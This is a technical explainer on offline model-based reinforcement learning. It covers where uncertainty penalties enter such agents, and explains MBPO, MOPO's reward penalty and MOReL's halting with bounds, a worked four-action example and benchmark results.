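# Where to place uncertainty penalties in model-based reinforcement learning agents

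## What can go wrong when an agent trains inside a model it has learned?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. A model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions will do, and then practises on those predictions. This practice is inexpensive and harms nobody, which matters if the agent is to steer a robot that can break or advise on a patient's treatment. But some predictions are wrong, and an agent that searches for the best-looking action will tend to find actions that these errors make look better than they are. An uncertainty penalty is one remedy. It lowers the estimated value of an action when the predictions behind it seem unreliable, so the agent avoids the action unless the expected gain outweighs the penalty. Designers have applied such penalties, and other forms of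 pessimism, to quite different parts of the agent, and the choice of part affects which errors they catch.

### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines an MDP by its states, actions, dynamics p(s′ | s, a), reward function r(s, a), discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and distribution of starting states. The dynamics give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The state must be Markov, meaning that it contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that sees only its current camera image. The robot can see the same image while moving at different speeds, which lead to different next positions, so the image alone is not a Markov state.

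A policy is a rule for picking actions. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects by following it, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the goal is to find a policy that maximizes expected return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so if rewards never exceed 2, no return can exceed 20.

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Because a return is one reward plus the discounted return from the next step, Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation. Learning algorithms use it to compute a Bellman target, r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy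 picks there, and move the estimate of Q(s, a) towards that target. The Q(s′, a′) in the target is also an estimate. Researchers call this bootstrapping, and because of it an error about one state can spread to all the states that lead there.

The model-based agents discussed here have four learned parts. The dynamics model predicts the next state. The reward head predicts the immediate reward and is often an extra output of the same network. The critic, or value head, estimates Q. The policy, or actor, picks the actions.

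### Learning from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′) collected by one or more earlier policies, and it can run no further trials. An online agent that wrongly expects a good result from an action will try it, observe the worse result and retrain the model on it. As Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO*, an offline agent gets no new data to correct the mistake.

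*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains why training the critic directly on recorded data, without a model, goes badly. Each update starts from a recorded pair (s, a), but its target needs the value of (s′, a′), where a′ comes from the new policy. If the data contain no instance of a′ in s′, the critic's value there is arbitrary, no update ever corrects it, and bootstrapping spreads it to the values of other pairs. A dynamics model can help because the agent can simulate taking a′ in s′ and train on the predicted result.

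### The base procedure

Most of the methods that follow modify one procedure, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues designed for online use. The offline version collects no new data and runs as follows.

1. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the record. Janner and colleagues use seven networks, each trained on its own random resample of the data. Every network takes a state and an action and outputs a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with a mean and a variance, over the next state and the reward.
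2. Draw a state from the record. Let the current policy choose an action, pick one of the networks at random, sample a next state and reward from its distribution, and continue from there for k steps. Store these imagined transitions, and repeat from many other recorded states.
3. Train the critic towards Bellman targets on a mixture of imagined and recorded transitions.
4. Adjust the policy towards actions to which the critic gives higher values, and return to step 2.

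Steps 3 and 4 usually use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

The rollouts in step 2 are short because errors compound. Each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so after a small error, the next prediction starts from a slightly wrong state. Janner and colleagues took a 450-step sequence of actions that makes a simulated one-legged robot hop and ran it through their learned model a thousand times. The predicted trajectories spread apart and lost the regular rhythm of the hopping. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough but still trained worse policies than shorter ones, and single-step rollouts were surprisingly hard to beat.

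They also prove a bound that shows how fast trust in a model drains away. If rollouts run to the full length of the task, the true return of a policy is at least its return in the model minus

C = 2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4r_max ε_π/(1 − γ).

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the model's error on the states that the data-collecting policy visits, and ε_π is the distance between the new policy and the data-collecting one. Both ε's measure total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With γ = 0.9 and r_max = 2, a model error of 0.01 permits a shortfall of 3.6 on a scale of returns that ends at 20, even if the policy doesn't change. If the policy also moves by 0.05, C rises to 43.6, which is more than the whole scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. The version of the bound for short rollouts, taken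 literally, is tightest at a rollout length of zero. But Janner and colleagues found that networks trained on more data lose accuracy more slowly as the policy moves away from the data, and with a low enough error under the new policy, the bound is tightest at a positive rollout length.

An agent that trains inside a learned model does not necessarily exploit the model's errors. Janner and colleagues found that a trained hopping policy's returns in the model and in the real simulator were highly correlated, and that across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. But their agent kept collecting fresh data. Yu and colleagues ran the same procedure offline on twelve datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of mostly simulated robot tasks in which 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. The agent beat SAC without a model on eleven of the twelve datasets,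 but on five of the twelve it lost to behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. On a mixture of expert and middling hopping data, cloning scored 111.9 and the model-based agent 56.0, with a standard deviation of 34.5 between runs. Using a model therefore helps, but an agent with no restraint on how it uses the model can perform worse than the behaviour recorded in its data.

### Ignorance and chance

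A prediction can be uncertain because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because there is too little data (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only the epistemic kind. A fair die stays unpredictable no matter how many throws one has seen, but if nobody has ever thrown a die, a few hundred throws would show whether it is loaded.

The ensemble in step 1 estimates randomness and ignorance separately. Each network's predicted variance is its estimate of the randomness. Ignorance appears as disagreement between the seven networks, which learn to make similar predictions where data are plentiful but can diverge where data are scarce. Bista's version of ensemble disagreement is the mean squared distance of the networks' predictions from their average. Ignorance matters most for model exploitation. A model that has learned the odds of a gamble correctly also gives the correct expected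 return, so an agent that takes the gamble has not been misled.

### Why random errors become overestimates

Errors in both directions don't cancel when the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose two actions are both worth 10 and each estimate is independently off by 1, up or down with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, which averages 10.5. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality to show that, in general, the expected maximum of several uncertain quantities is at least as large as the maximum of their expectations.

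Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show that taking the maximum of estimated values can cause overestimation whatever the source of the errors. If a state has m actions of equal true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of C > 0, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For instance, if three of four estimates are too high by 1 and the fourth is too low by 3, the errors cancel, C is 3, and the maximum is 1 too high. In another demonstration, they fitted smooth curves to exact, noise-free values at a handful of states, using a different handful for each of ten actions. The maximum of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. The individual curves had the largest errors where the sampled states were far apart. A more flexible curve passed through every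 sample but had larger errors between them, which is a concern when training a large network on data with gaps.

Overestimating every action's value by the same amount would do no harm, because the ranking of actions would stay the same. Real errors differ between actions, and bootstrapping then spreads a false ranking. On two Atari games where the overestimates were extreme, van Hasselt and colleagues saw an agent's scores fall just as its value estimates began to grow out of control. Their remedy, Double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to select an action and another to value it. This helps, but *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the common deep-network version as only a partial cure. Averaging several estimates does not fully remove the bias either, because, as *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) notes, the average of a finite number of upward biases is still an upward bias.

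Step 4 of the base procedure pushes the policy towards whatever the critic rates highest, so it amounts to a maximum over actions, although the procedure contains no explicit one. The policy's search selects among the model's errors in the same way. Ordinary prediction involves no such selection, but here a model can be, as Bista puts it, "wrong in the direction the policy wants".

### Three errors and four actions

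When the agent trains on an imagined transition, the target is r̂ + γQ(ŝ′, a′), where hats mark predictions. The predicted reward r̂, the predicted next state ŝ′ and the value function Q can each be wrong while the other two are right.

The predicted next state ŝ′ can differ from the state the agent would really reach. The predicted reward r̂ can be wrong even when ŝ′ is right. This error cannot arise if the designer knows the reward function, since, as Yu and colleagues remark, it then doesn't need to be learned. Even when both predictions are right, the value Q(ŝ′, a′) can be wrong because the critic has never trained at ŝ′. This can happen at a state that rollouts reach only at their last step. Sims and colleagues, who documented the resulting failure, call this an edge-of-reach state.

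A small example shows how the three differ. The discount factor is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 2, so no value can exceed 20. The agent can take four actions from a starting state that the record covers well.

The action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is. It appears many times in the record, and the agent correctly estimates that staying forever is worth 10.

"Leap" is untried. The model predicts that it gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 20. Suppose the critic is right about that state, which appears in the record and gives a reward of 2 at every step. The estimate for leaping is then 0.9 × 20 = 18. In fact, leaping leads to a different state, which never gives any reward, and the true value of leaping is 0.

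"Press" brings the agent back to the start, and the dynamics model predicts this correctly and with good evidence. What the record lacks is any example of what pressing pays. The reward head extrapolates from other cases and arrives at 2. Since the agent is back where it began, it can press again, and the imagined return from doing so for ever is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The real reward is 0 each time, and so is the return. (Pressing once and then staying would be worth 9, still less than staying from the outset.)

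"Drift" earns no reward and leads to a state outside the recorded data. The model predicts both the reward and the next state correctly. Suppose rollouts last one step. A rollout that drifts from the start then ends in the new state, so that state appears in the training data only as the end of a transition. Its estimated value is used in training targets, but no update corrects it. The state's true value is 5, so drifting is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The agent has two critics, which started from different random parameters, and nothing in training has made them agree on this state. One values it at 20 and the other at 4.

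| Action | Imagined outcome | Estimated value | True value | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 at every step | 10 | 10 | none |
| Leap | 0, then a state worth 20 | 18 | 0 | dynamics |
| Press, repeatedly | 2 at every step | 20 | 0 | reward |
| Drift | 0, then a state worth 20 or 4 | 18 or 3.6 | 4.5 | value of the next state |

An agent that trusts these estimates keeps pressing forever and earns nothing. Repairing only the reward head doesn't help, because the agent then estimates that leaping is far better than staying, and leaping also earns nothing. If the dynamics are repaired too, the outcome depends on how the agent combines its critics. If it averages them, it values the new state at 12 and drifting at 10.8, which still beats staying. Only an agent that is free of all three errors, or cautious enough about all three, chooses to stay and earns 10.

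### Where pessimism can enter

Pessimism here means judging a policy by a deliberately low estimate of its return. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) reviews methods that apply it at five different points. Some subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model's uncertainty is high. Some stop an imagined trajectory when it enters territory the model does not cover, and attach a low reward to the stop. Others add a term to the critic's loss that pushes values down on imagined data and holds them up on recorded data. Pessimism can also be applied to the dynamics model itself, by training its parameters to predict poor outcomes for the current policy while still fitting the recorded data. Finally, the agent can lower the value estimate used in the Bellman target, for example by taking the smallest of several critics' values.

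## What does subtracting model uncertainty from the reward protect against?

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, is the standard example of a penalty on the predicted reward. Yu and colleagues took the offline version of MBPO and changed one thing in step 2. Before the agent stores an imagined transition, it replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a).

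Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the dynamics model may be about what follows action a in state s, and λ is a positive weight. The critic and the policy train as before, but on the lowered rewards. An action with uncertain consequences earns less reward when the agent takes it, and bootstrapping also lowers the estimated values of earlier actions that lead to it.

The method reduces the agent's reward when the model may be wrong about states, so it needs a factor that converts state error into units of reward. Yu and colleagues derive one, and their derivation shows which errors the penalty covers.

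### The cost of a wrong next state

Take a policy π and two MDPs that share their rewards, starting states and discount factor. One has the real dynamics p, the other the learned dynamics p̂. Write η(π) for the policy's return in the real MDP and η̂(π) for its return in the model. The telescoping lemma gives the exact difference:

η̂(π) − η(π) = E[γG(s₀, a₀) + γ²G(s₁, a₁) + γ³G(s₂, a₂) + …].

G(s, a) is the expected value of the next state under p̂ minus its expected value under p, where value means the policy's value in the real environment. The expectation is over the states and actions that π visits in the model.

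The proof uses trajectories that run in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment after that, with expected return W_j. W₀ is the real return, and W_j approaches the model return as j grows, so the model return minus the real return is the sum of the changes W_{j+1} − W_j. The trajectories behind W_j and W_{j+1} are alike up to and including the action at step j, and differ only in whether the real environment or the model supplies the next state. Both then continue in the real environment. Each change therefore equals γ^{j+1} times the expected G at step j, and adding the changes gives the lemma.

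In the four-action example, leaping involves a single wrong prediction. The model predicts a state worth 20, but the agent lands in a state worth 0. G is therefore 20, and the lemma gives 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is the entire difference between the imagined and real returns.

The expectation is over imagined states, which the agent can sample as often as needed. But the agent can't compute G, because G depends on the real dynamics and on the policy's real values. Yu and colleagues therefore replace G with an upper bound on its size. If all values lie between 0 and 20, moving a probability of δ from some next states to others changes the expected value by at most 20δ. The total variation distance between two distributions, which runs from 0 to 1, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. So the size of G is at most 20 times the total variation distance between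 the learned and the true dynamics.

The same argument works for other distances. An integral probability metric is the largest difference between two distributions in the expected value of any function in a given class. Bounded functions give total variation. Functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance give the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far the probability has to move.

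The choice of distance matters when the world is deterministic, as in D4RL's simulated robot tasks. If the model predicts a landing point one millimetre away from the real one, the two distributions don't overlap and total variation is 1, the same as if the prediction were several metres off. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Wasserstein distance in this case is the distance between the predicted and real next states. If values change by at most 4 per metre and the prediction is half a metre off, G is at most 2. But the Wasserstein version needs a value function without sudden jumps, and when a robot is about to fall over, a centimetre's difference in position can remove most of the state's value.

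Whichever distance the designer picks, |G| is at most some constant c times that distance. Suppose the agent has an estimator u that is at least as large as this distance at every state and action. With λ = γc, the penalty λu is then at least γ|G| everywhere, so no policy can have a higher return in the penalised MDP than in reality. An MDP built to have this property is called a pessimistic MDP.

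The bound by Janner and colleagues subtracts a single amount from the whole return, whereas MOPO's derivation penalizes individual transitions. The agent can therefore search for policies that avoid transitions with large penalties, and it isn't penalized for departing from the recorded behaviour if the model predicts the consequences correctly.

### The guarantee and its main assumption

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest return in the penalised MDP. The theorem by Yu and colleagues states that for every policy π,

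η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π),

where ε(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along π's imagined trajectories. The proof is short. The real return of π̂ is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of π, because π̂ is the best policy in the penalised MDP. The penalised return of π is its return in the model minus λε(π), and its return in the model is at most λε(π) below its real return. Those two shortfalls add up to 2λε(π).

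If π is the policy that collected the data, the model is usually accurate on the states it visits, so ε is small and π̂ can't do much worse than π. The theorem also holds for policies that nobody has run. If one of them does better than the data-collecting policy and the model predicts its consequences well, π̂ must do at least nearly as well as that better policy.

How close depends heavily on u. In the example, staying forever earns 10 and λ is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If u is 0.01 at every step, ε is 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, and the guaranteed return is 10 − 2 × 18 × 0.1 = 6.4. The bound by Janner and colleagues gives the same loss of 3.6 for a model error of 0.01 and an unchanged policy. If u is 0.1 at every step, the guaranteed return drops to −26, which is lower than any return the agent could get. A NeurIPS reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper called the bound "very loose in general" and attributed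 this to its generality. The bound allows for the worst value function that fits the assumptions, so λ is far larger than any reward.

The proof requires u to bound the model's error everywhere. An estimator that is right on average is not enough, because the policy search looks for actions with high penalised returns, and an action can score well because its u is too low, just as it can because its predicted outcome is too good. The bound can't be checked outside the recorded data, where there is no observed next state to compare with the prediction. It may also fail close to the data. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a MOPO-style penalty on data from a four-legged robot and found errors larger than the ensemble's spread implied, even one step ahead.

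The proof also assumes that the reward function is known and that π̂ is exactly optimal in the penalised MDP. In practice, an agent finds its policy using a critic that can be wrong.

### The four actions with a penalty

Suppose that u equals the true total variation distance at every state and action. This is the best case for the method.

| Action | Estimate without penalty | u | Estimate with penalty | True value |
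|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Leap | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Press, repeatedly | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Drift | 18 or 3.6 | 0 | 18 or 3.6 | 4.5 |

Leaping never leads to the predicted state, so u is 1 and the penalty is 18. The estimate falls from 18 to 0, which happens to be right because the true next state is as bad as the bound allows. If the true next state had been worth 19, the penalty would still have been 18 and the estimate would have been far too low.

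The agent chooses "stay" over "leap" only if 18 − 18u is below 10, so u must exceed 4/9. If the estimator puts the chance of a wrong landing at 40%, the penalized estimate for leaping is 10.8, and the agent leaps and earns nothing. The penalty has the right sign and applies to the right transition, but it is too small to change the decision.

Pressing keeps its false value of 20 because the model correctly predicts where pressing leads. The error is in the reward, which the theory takes as given.

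Drifting also goes unpenalised, because the error is in the critic and an accurate estimate of the model's error is zero. An agent that averages its two critics still prefers drifting to staying. The theorem still holds, but it applies to the optimal policy in the penalised MDP, which an agent with a faulty critic hasn't found.

### The estimator in the code

Computing the distance between the learned and true dynamics requires knowing the true dynamics, so Yu and colleagues use a substitute, u. For each of the seven networks in the ensemble, the code squares the predicted standard deviations, adds the squares and takes the square root. The largest of the seven results is u. Lu and colleagues note that only the five networks with the best validation scores generate the imagined transitions, while all seven count towards the penalty.

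The estimator u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble outputs, so it does not measure how much the networks disagree. Suppose one network predicts that a robot's next position is 0 metres, another predicts 5 metres, and both output a standard deviation of 0.1. Then u is only 0.1, despite the 5-metre gap between their predictions. If both instead predict 2 metres but one outputs a standard deviation of 3, u is 3 even though they agree on the position. Lu and colleagues therefore call the estimator "Max Aleatoric", after the kind of uncertainty a predicted variance is supposed to express, and *VIPO* (2025), a later paper on penalised offline learning, uses nearly the same name.

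Descriptions of MOPO often misstate how it measures uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that MOPO-style methods typically use epistemic uncertainty, estimated by ensemble disagreement. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) gives the correct formula but says elsewhere that MOPO relies on disagreement between ensemble members. The confusion is understandable because the theory needs an estimate of the model's error, and disagreement seems a more natural choice than the measure MOPO uses.

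The NeurIPS reviewers of Yu and colleagues' paper raised this issue. One noted that the simulated robots move deterministically, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and that uncertainty from lack of knowledge matters more than randomness anyway. Another complained that without the theory the method comes down to "we tried this regularisation and it worked". Yu and colleagues had written that the estimator lacks theoretical guarantees, but they defended it because it performs well and because taking the largest of the seven values is more cautious than taking the mean. When a reviewer asked about the mean, Yu and colleagues tried it on one task, and the two versions scored within 1% of each other.

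The learned standard deviation probably works because it measures more than randomness. A network trained to make the recorded outcomes probable has to predict a higher variance wherever its mean prediction misses them, whatever the cause. In a deterministic simulator, all of that variance reflects the network's failure to fit the data. This explains why u is high at recorded states that are hard to predict, but not why it should be high where there are no data, since the variance there is an extrapolation. Even so, Lu and colleagues found that the learned standard deviation ranked the model's errors almost as well as disagreement did.

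Yu and colleagues also ran a comparison that addresses the reviewers' objection. They trained agents with no penalty, with the standard-deviation penalty, with a disagreement penalty (the largest distance between any network's mean prediction and the average of all of them), and with a penalty based on the model's true prediction error, taken from the simulator. Both estimated penalties did clearly better than none. They did about equally well on the D4RL tasks, but the standard deviation did better on two tasks that require the agent to go beyond the data. The true error did slightly better than the estimates on most tasks. So on these benchmarks, a perfect measure of the model's error would have added little, and having a penalty mattered more than which estimate the agent used. But an estimator can produce good policies on a few tasks without bounding the error everywhere, so the experiment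 doesn't show that the theorem's assumption holds.

### Setting the weight

In the theory, λ is γc. In practice the designer doesn't know c, and u has no fixed relation to the distance in the theorem, so λ has to be tuned. Yu and colleagues tried λ values of 1 and 5 and rollout lengths of 1 and 5 steps. Finding the best setting requires running the resulting policies in the real environment. Offline agents are supposed to do without such trials, but Benechehab and colleagues acknowledge that current offline algorithms still get a budget for them.

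The weight can also be adjusted automatically. Lu and colleagues changed λ during training to steer the typical penalty λu towards 1, with the same target for every task. With 20-step rollouts and a different uncertainty estimate, this averaged 49.0 on the twelve D4RL datasets, while their own run of MOPO, tuned separately for each task, averaged 34.2. Several things changed at once, so the gain can't all be attributed to the automatic weight. But the result does show that tuning over such a small set of values had left performance well below what was possible.

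### MOPO against the same agent without a penalty

The natural comparison is offline MBPO, which is the same agent with λ = 0. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, MOPO scored higher than offline MBPO on eleven of the twelve D4RL datasets. Six of them show the pattern. "Mixed" data contain everything an agent recorded while training from scratch to medium skill, and "medium-expert" data combine data from a medium-skill policy and an expert policy.

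| Dataset | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 47.3 | 53.1 |
| Hopper, mixed | 49.8 | 67.5 |
| Walker, mixed | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 9.7 | 63.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 56.0 | 23.7 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 7.6 | 44.6 |

On mixed data the penalised agent wins on all three robots. These datasets suit a model-based agent because they contain many kinds of behaviour, so the model is accurate in a wide range of situations and the agent can combine the best parts of each behaviour. But the margins are less certain than they look. On the mixed hopper data, the standard deviation between runs was 24.7 for MOPO and 30.4 for MBPO, both larger than the difference between their averages.

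The one loss came on the medium-expert hopper data, where the penalty cut the score by more than half, although even the unpenalised agent had done far worse than simply copying the recorded actions. In theory the agent shouldn't do worse than copying, since copying is one of the policies to which the theorem compares π̂. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which applies the method to drug dosing, describes the same weakness in general terms. With well-calibrated uncertainty and a properly tuned λ, MOPO should only improve on the recorded behaviour, but in practice it often fails to recover expert performance present in the data.

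Lu and colleagues greatly improved MOPO's score on this dataset without changing the uncertainty estimator. Their own run of MOPO scored 24.9, close to the original result. They then used an automatic search to choose the type of penalty, the weight, the rollout length and the number of networks. The best configuration kept the same maximum-standard-deviation estimator, with a weight of 39, rollouts of 43 steps and twelve networks. It scored 105.8, with little variation between runs. Because weight, rollout length and ensemble size all changed together, this result doesn't show how much each contributed. But the best weight was almost eight times the largest value that Yu and colleagues had tried.

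### Tasks that require leaving the data

An agent that never strays from the recorded behaviour is safe from most model errors, but it can't learn anything new. Yu and colleagues designed two tasks to test whether an agent trained with their uncertainty penalty can still learn new behaviour. In halfcheetah-jump, the data come from an agent that was learning to make a two-legged robot run. Its reward was forward speed, capped at 3, minus a small penalty for large movements. They then recalculated all the recorded rewards, adding 15 times the robot's height above its starting position. The new agent has to use these data to learn to jump while running, even though jumping earned no reward when the data were recorded.

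In ant-angle, the data come from a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new reward is its speed in a direction 30 degrees to the side. Yu and colleagues later made the task harder by increasing the angle. The returns below are raw scores, not D4RL percentages. The recorded returns use the new rewards.

| Task | Average recorded return | Best recorded return | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
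| Halfcheetah-jump | −1,023 | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant-angle, 30° | 867 | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |
| Ant-angle, 45° | 1,106 | 3,169 | – | 2,571 |
| Ant-angle, 60° | 847 | 1,954 | – | 841 |
| Ant-angle, 90° | −902 | 839 | – | −503 |

On the jumping task, MOPO's return is more than twice that of the best recorded trajectory. MBPO, which uses a model without the penalty, also beats that trajectory, so most of the improvement comes from having a model. The penalty raises the average return further and reduces the standard deviation between runs from 1,262 to 144. On ant-angle at 30 degrees, the penalty matters far more, because the agent without it earns almost no return.

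The advantage disappears at wider angles. At 45 degrees, MOPO still does much better than the average recorded trajectory but no longer matches the best one. At 60 degrees it is no better than the average, and at 90 degrees its return is negative. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO can't generalise to a task whose solution lies completely outside the data. A penalty on uncertain transitions can steer the agent towards the accurate parts of the model, but it doesn't improve the model's accuracy in a direction in which the robot has hardly ever moved.

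### The price of a risky passage

MOPO's penalty lowers the reward for uncertain transitions without forbidding them, so an agent can cross a short stretch of high model uncertainty if the reward beyond it is large enough. Yu and colleagues mention this as a possible advantage over methods that end an imagined trajectory as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold.

Suppose the agent in the example had one more option, an untried shortcut. The model predicts that it gives no reward and leads to a well-recorded state worth 20, and u is 0.3. The shortcut's predicted value is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the penalty is 18 × 0.3 = 5.4. That leaves 12.6, which is more than the 10 for staying, so the agent takes the shortcut. If u is a true bound, this is the right decision even in the worst case, where the agent has a 30% chance of ending up in a worthless state and the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 20 =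 12.6.

If the passage takes two such steps instead of one, the agent incurs the penalty twice and reaches the reward later, so its estimated return falls to 5.9 and the agent stays where it is. An agent that halted every imagined trajectory at, say, u = 0.2 would reject both passages without considering the reward beyond them.

A soft penalty seems to suit the kind of errors that learned models make. Lu and colleagues trained policies to exploit a model of the hopper, then replayed each step of the imagined trajectories in the real simulator to measure the prediction error. Averaged over thousands of trajectories, the error grew with the length of the rollout. But within a single trajectory it mostly came in brief spikes, after which the agent could return to accurate predictions or to states like those in the data. Some spikes occurred close to the data, and some predictions far from the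 data were accurate. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be a reason to penalise individual bad transitions and let the trajectory continue.

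## What changes when imagined trajectories are halted in unknown states?

MOPO's penalty lowers the reward for an uncertain prediction but lets the imagined trajectory continue. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), short for model-based offline reinforcement learning, stops the trajectory instead. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. When the agent reaches an unknown pair in the learned model, it moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays permanently and receives a low reward at every step. The agent therefore learns to avoid unknown pairs, however good their predicted outcomes look.

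### Building the halted model

The method has four steps.

1. Fit a dynamics model to the record.
2. Build a detector. It labels a pair (s, a) "known" if the designer can guarantee that the total variation distance between the learned and the true next-state distributions is at most a small number α. It labels every other pair "unknown".
3. Add the HALT state. Known pairs keep their rewards and predicted next states. Unknown pairs lead to HALT, where every step pays −κ.
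4. Search for the policy with the highest return in this pessimistic MDP.

The detector labels a state-action pair known or unknown according to what the designer can guarantee, so the model may well be right about a pair labelled unknown. A pair that is missing from the data can also count as known if there are enough data nearby or the model generalises well, so the known region can be larger than the set of pairs in the data.

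In the formal definition, an unknown state-action pair still receives its ordinary reward, and the −κ penalty starts one step later. The accompanying prose assigns −κ to the unknown pair as well, but the calculations below follow the formal definition.

### The four actions with halting

The theory sets κ to R_max, the largest absolute value a reward can have. In the four-action example R_max is 2, so HALT has a value of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. An unknown leap gives zero reward and leads to HALT, so its value is 0.9 × (−20) = −18.

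| Action | Label | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | known | 10 | 10 |
| Leap, if the detector flags it | unknown | −18 | 0 |
| Leap, if the detector misses it | known | 18 | 0 |
| Press, repeatedly | known | 20 | 0 |
| Drift, with long rollouts | known | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If the detector flags leaping, the model's predicted outcome no longer affects the action's value. Suppose the model was right and leaping really was worth 18. The record would still contain no leaps, so the detector could flag the action, and the agent would then get only 10.

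Pressing keeps its false value of 20, as it did under MOPO's penalty, because the model predicts the next state correctly. Kidambi and colleagues assume that the reward function is known. In their experiments they add the velocity of the robot's centre of mass to the state and compute the reward from it, so a separate reward error can't arise. If a designer trains a reward head instead, such errors can arise, and halting doesn't prevent them.

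### What the bound guarantees

Write η(π) for a policy's real return and η_p(π) for its return in the pessimistic MDP. With κ = R_max, Kidambi and colleagues prove that every policy satisfies

η(π) − S − M − H ≤ η_p(π) ≤ η(π) + S + M,

where

- S = 2R_max/(1 − γ) × the total variation distance between the real and the learned distributions of starting states,
- M = 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² × α,
- H = 2R_max/(1 − γ) × E[γ^T].

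S is the loss from starting imagined trajectories in the wrong states. M is the loss from the errors that remain in the known region. In the example, M equals 360α, so an α of 0.01 gives a loss of 3.6, the same as this model error gave in the two earlier bounds. H is the loss from halting. T, the hitting time, is the number of steps before the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment.

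The proof uses an MDP halfway between the real and the pessimistic one, which has the real dynamics but halts at unknown pairs. In the known region, its next-state distributions differ from the learned ones by at most α. One can therefore match trajectories from the halfway and the pessimistic MDP so that they separate with probability at most α at each step. The probability that they have separated after t steps is at most tα, and once separated, their rewards differ by at most 2R_max per step. Discounting and adding these differences gives M.

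The halfway MDP and the real MDP agree until the policy reaches an unknown pair. After that, the halted trajectory receives −R_max per step, while the real one receives at most R_max. The gap in return is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), discounted by γ^T, which gives H. Halting can't raise the return, because no real reward is lower than −R_max, so the right-hand side of the bound has no H term.

The right-hand side protects against model exploitation by ensuring that no policy looks much better than it is. The left-hand side limits how far the agent can undervalue a good policy. Together they imply that the learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most 2S + 2M + H, where H is the term for the optimal policy, plus whatever the planner loses by not finding the best policy in the pessimistic MDP. More data shrink S and M towards zero, but H remains if the data never cover what the optimal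 policy does.

In the example, H is 40 × E[γ^T]. If the optimal policy begins with an unknown action, H is 40, the full difference between the lowest and highest returns that the bound allows for. If the policy reaches its first unknown pair after 10 steps, H is 13.9, and after 50 steps it is 0.2. A policy that never reaches one has an infinite hitting time, so its H is 0. This applies to the data-collecting policy once the record is large enough, so MOReL should then do at least about as well as that policy.

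Earlier guarantees depended on the share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends outside the data. A bound based on the hitting time can be much tighter. If a policy enters unknown states after 20 steps and stays in them, H is 4.9, whereas the corresponding bound based on time spent there is 48.6.

### A loss that no offline method can avoid

Kidambi and colleagues also show that a better algorithm can't remove this loss in the worst case. Their example is a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of three actions leads forward, and a wrong choice sets the agent back. The data-collecting policy sometimes starts at the far end and stays there. Otherwise it moves back and forth between the first two states, so the data doesn't show which action leads forward from the second state or any later one.

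With γ = 0.99, the chain is 46 steps long, and the optimal policy crosses it in that many steps. A policy learned from the recorded data has to guess and needs at least 10,000 steps on average, by which time discounting has reduced the reward to almost nothing.

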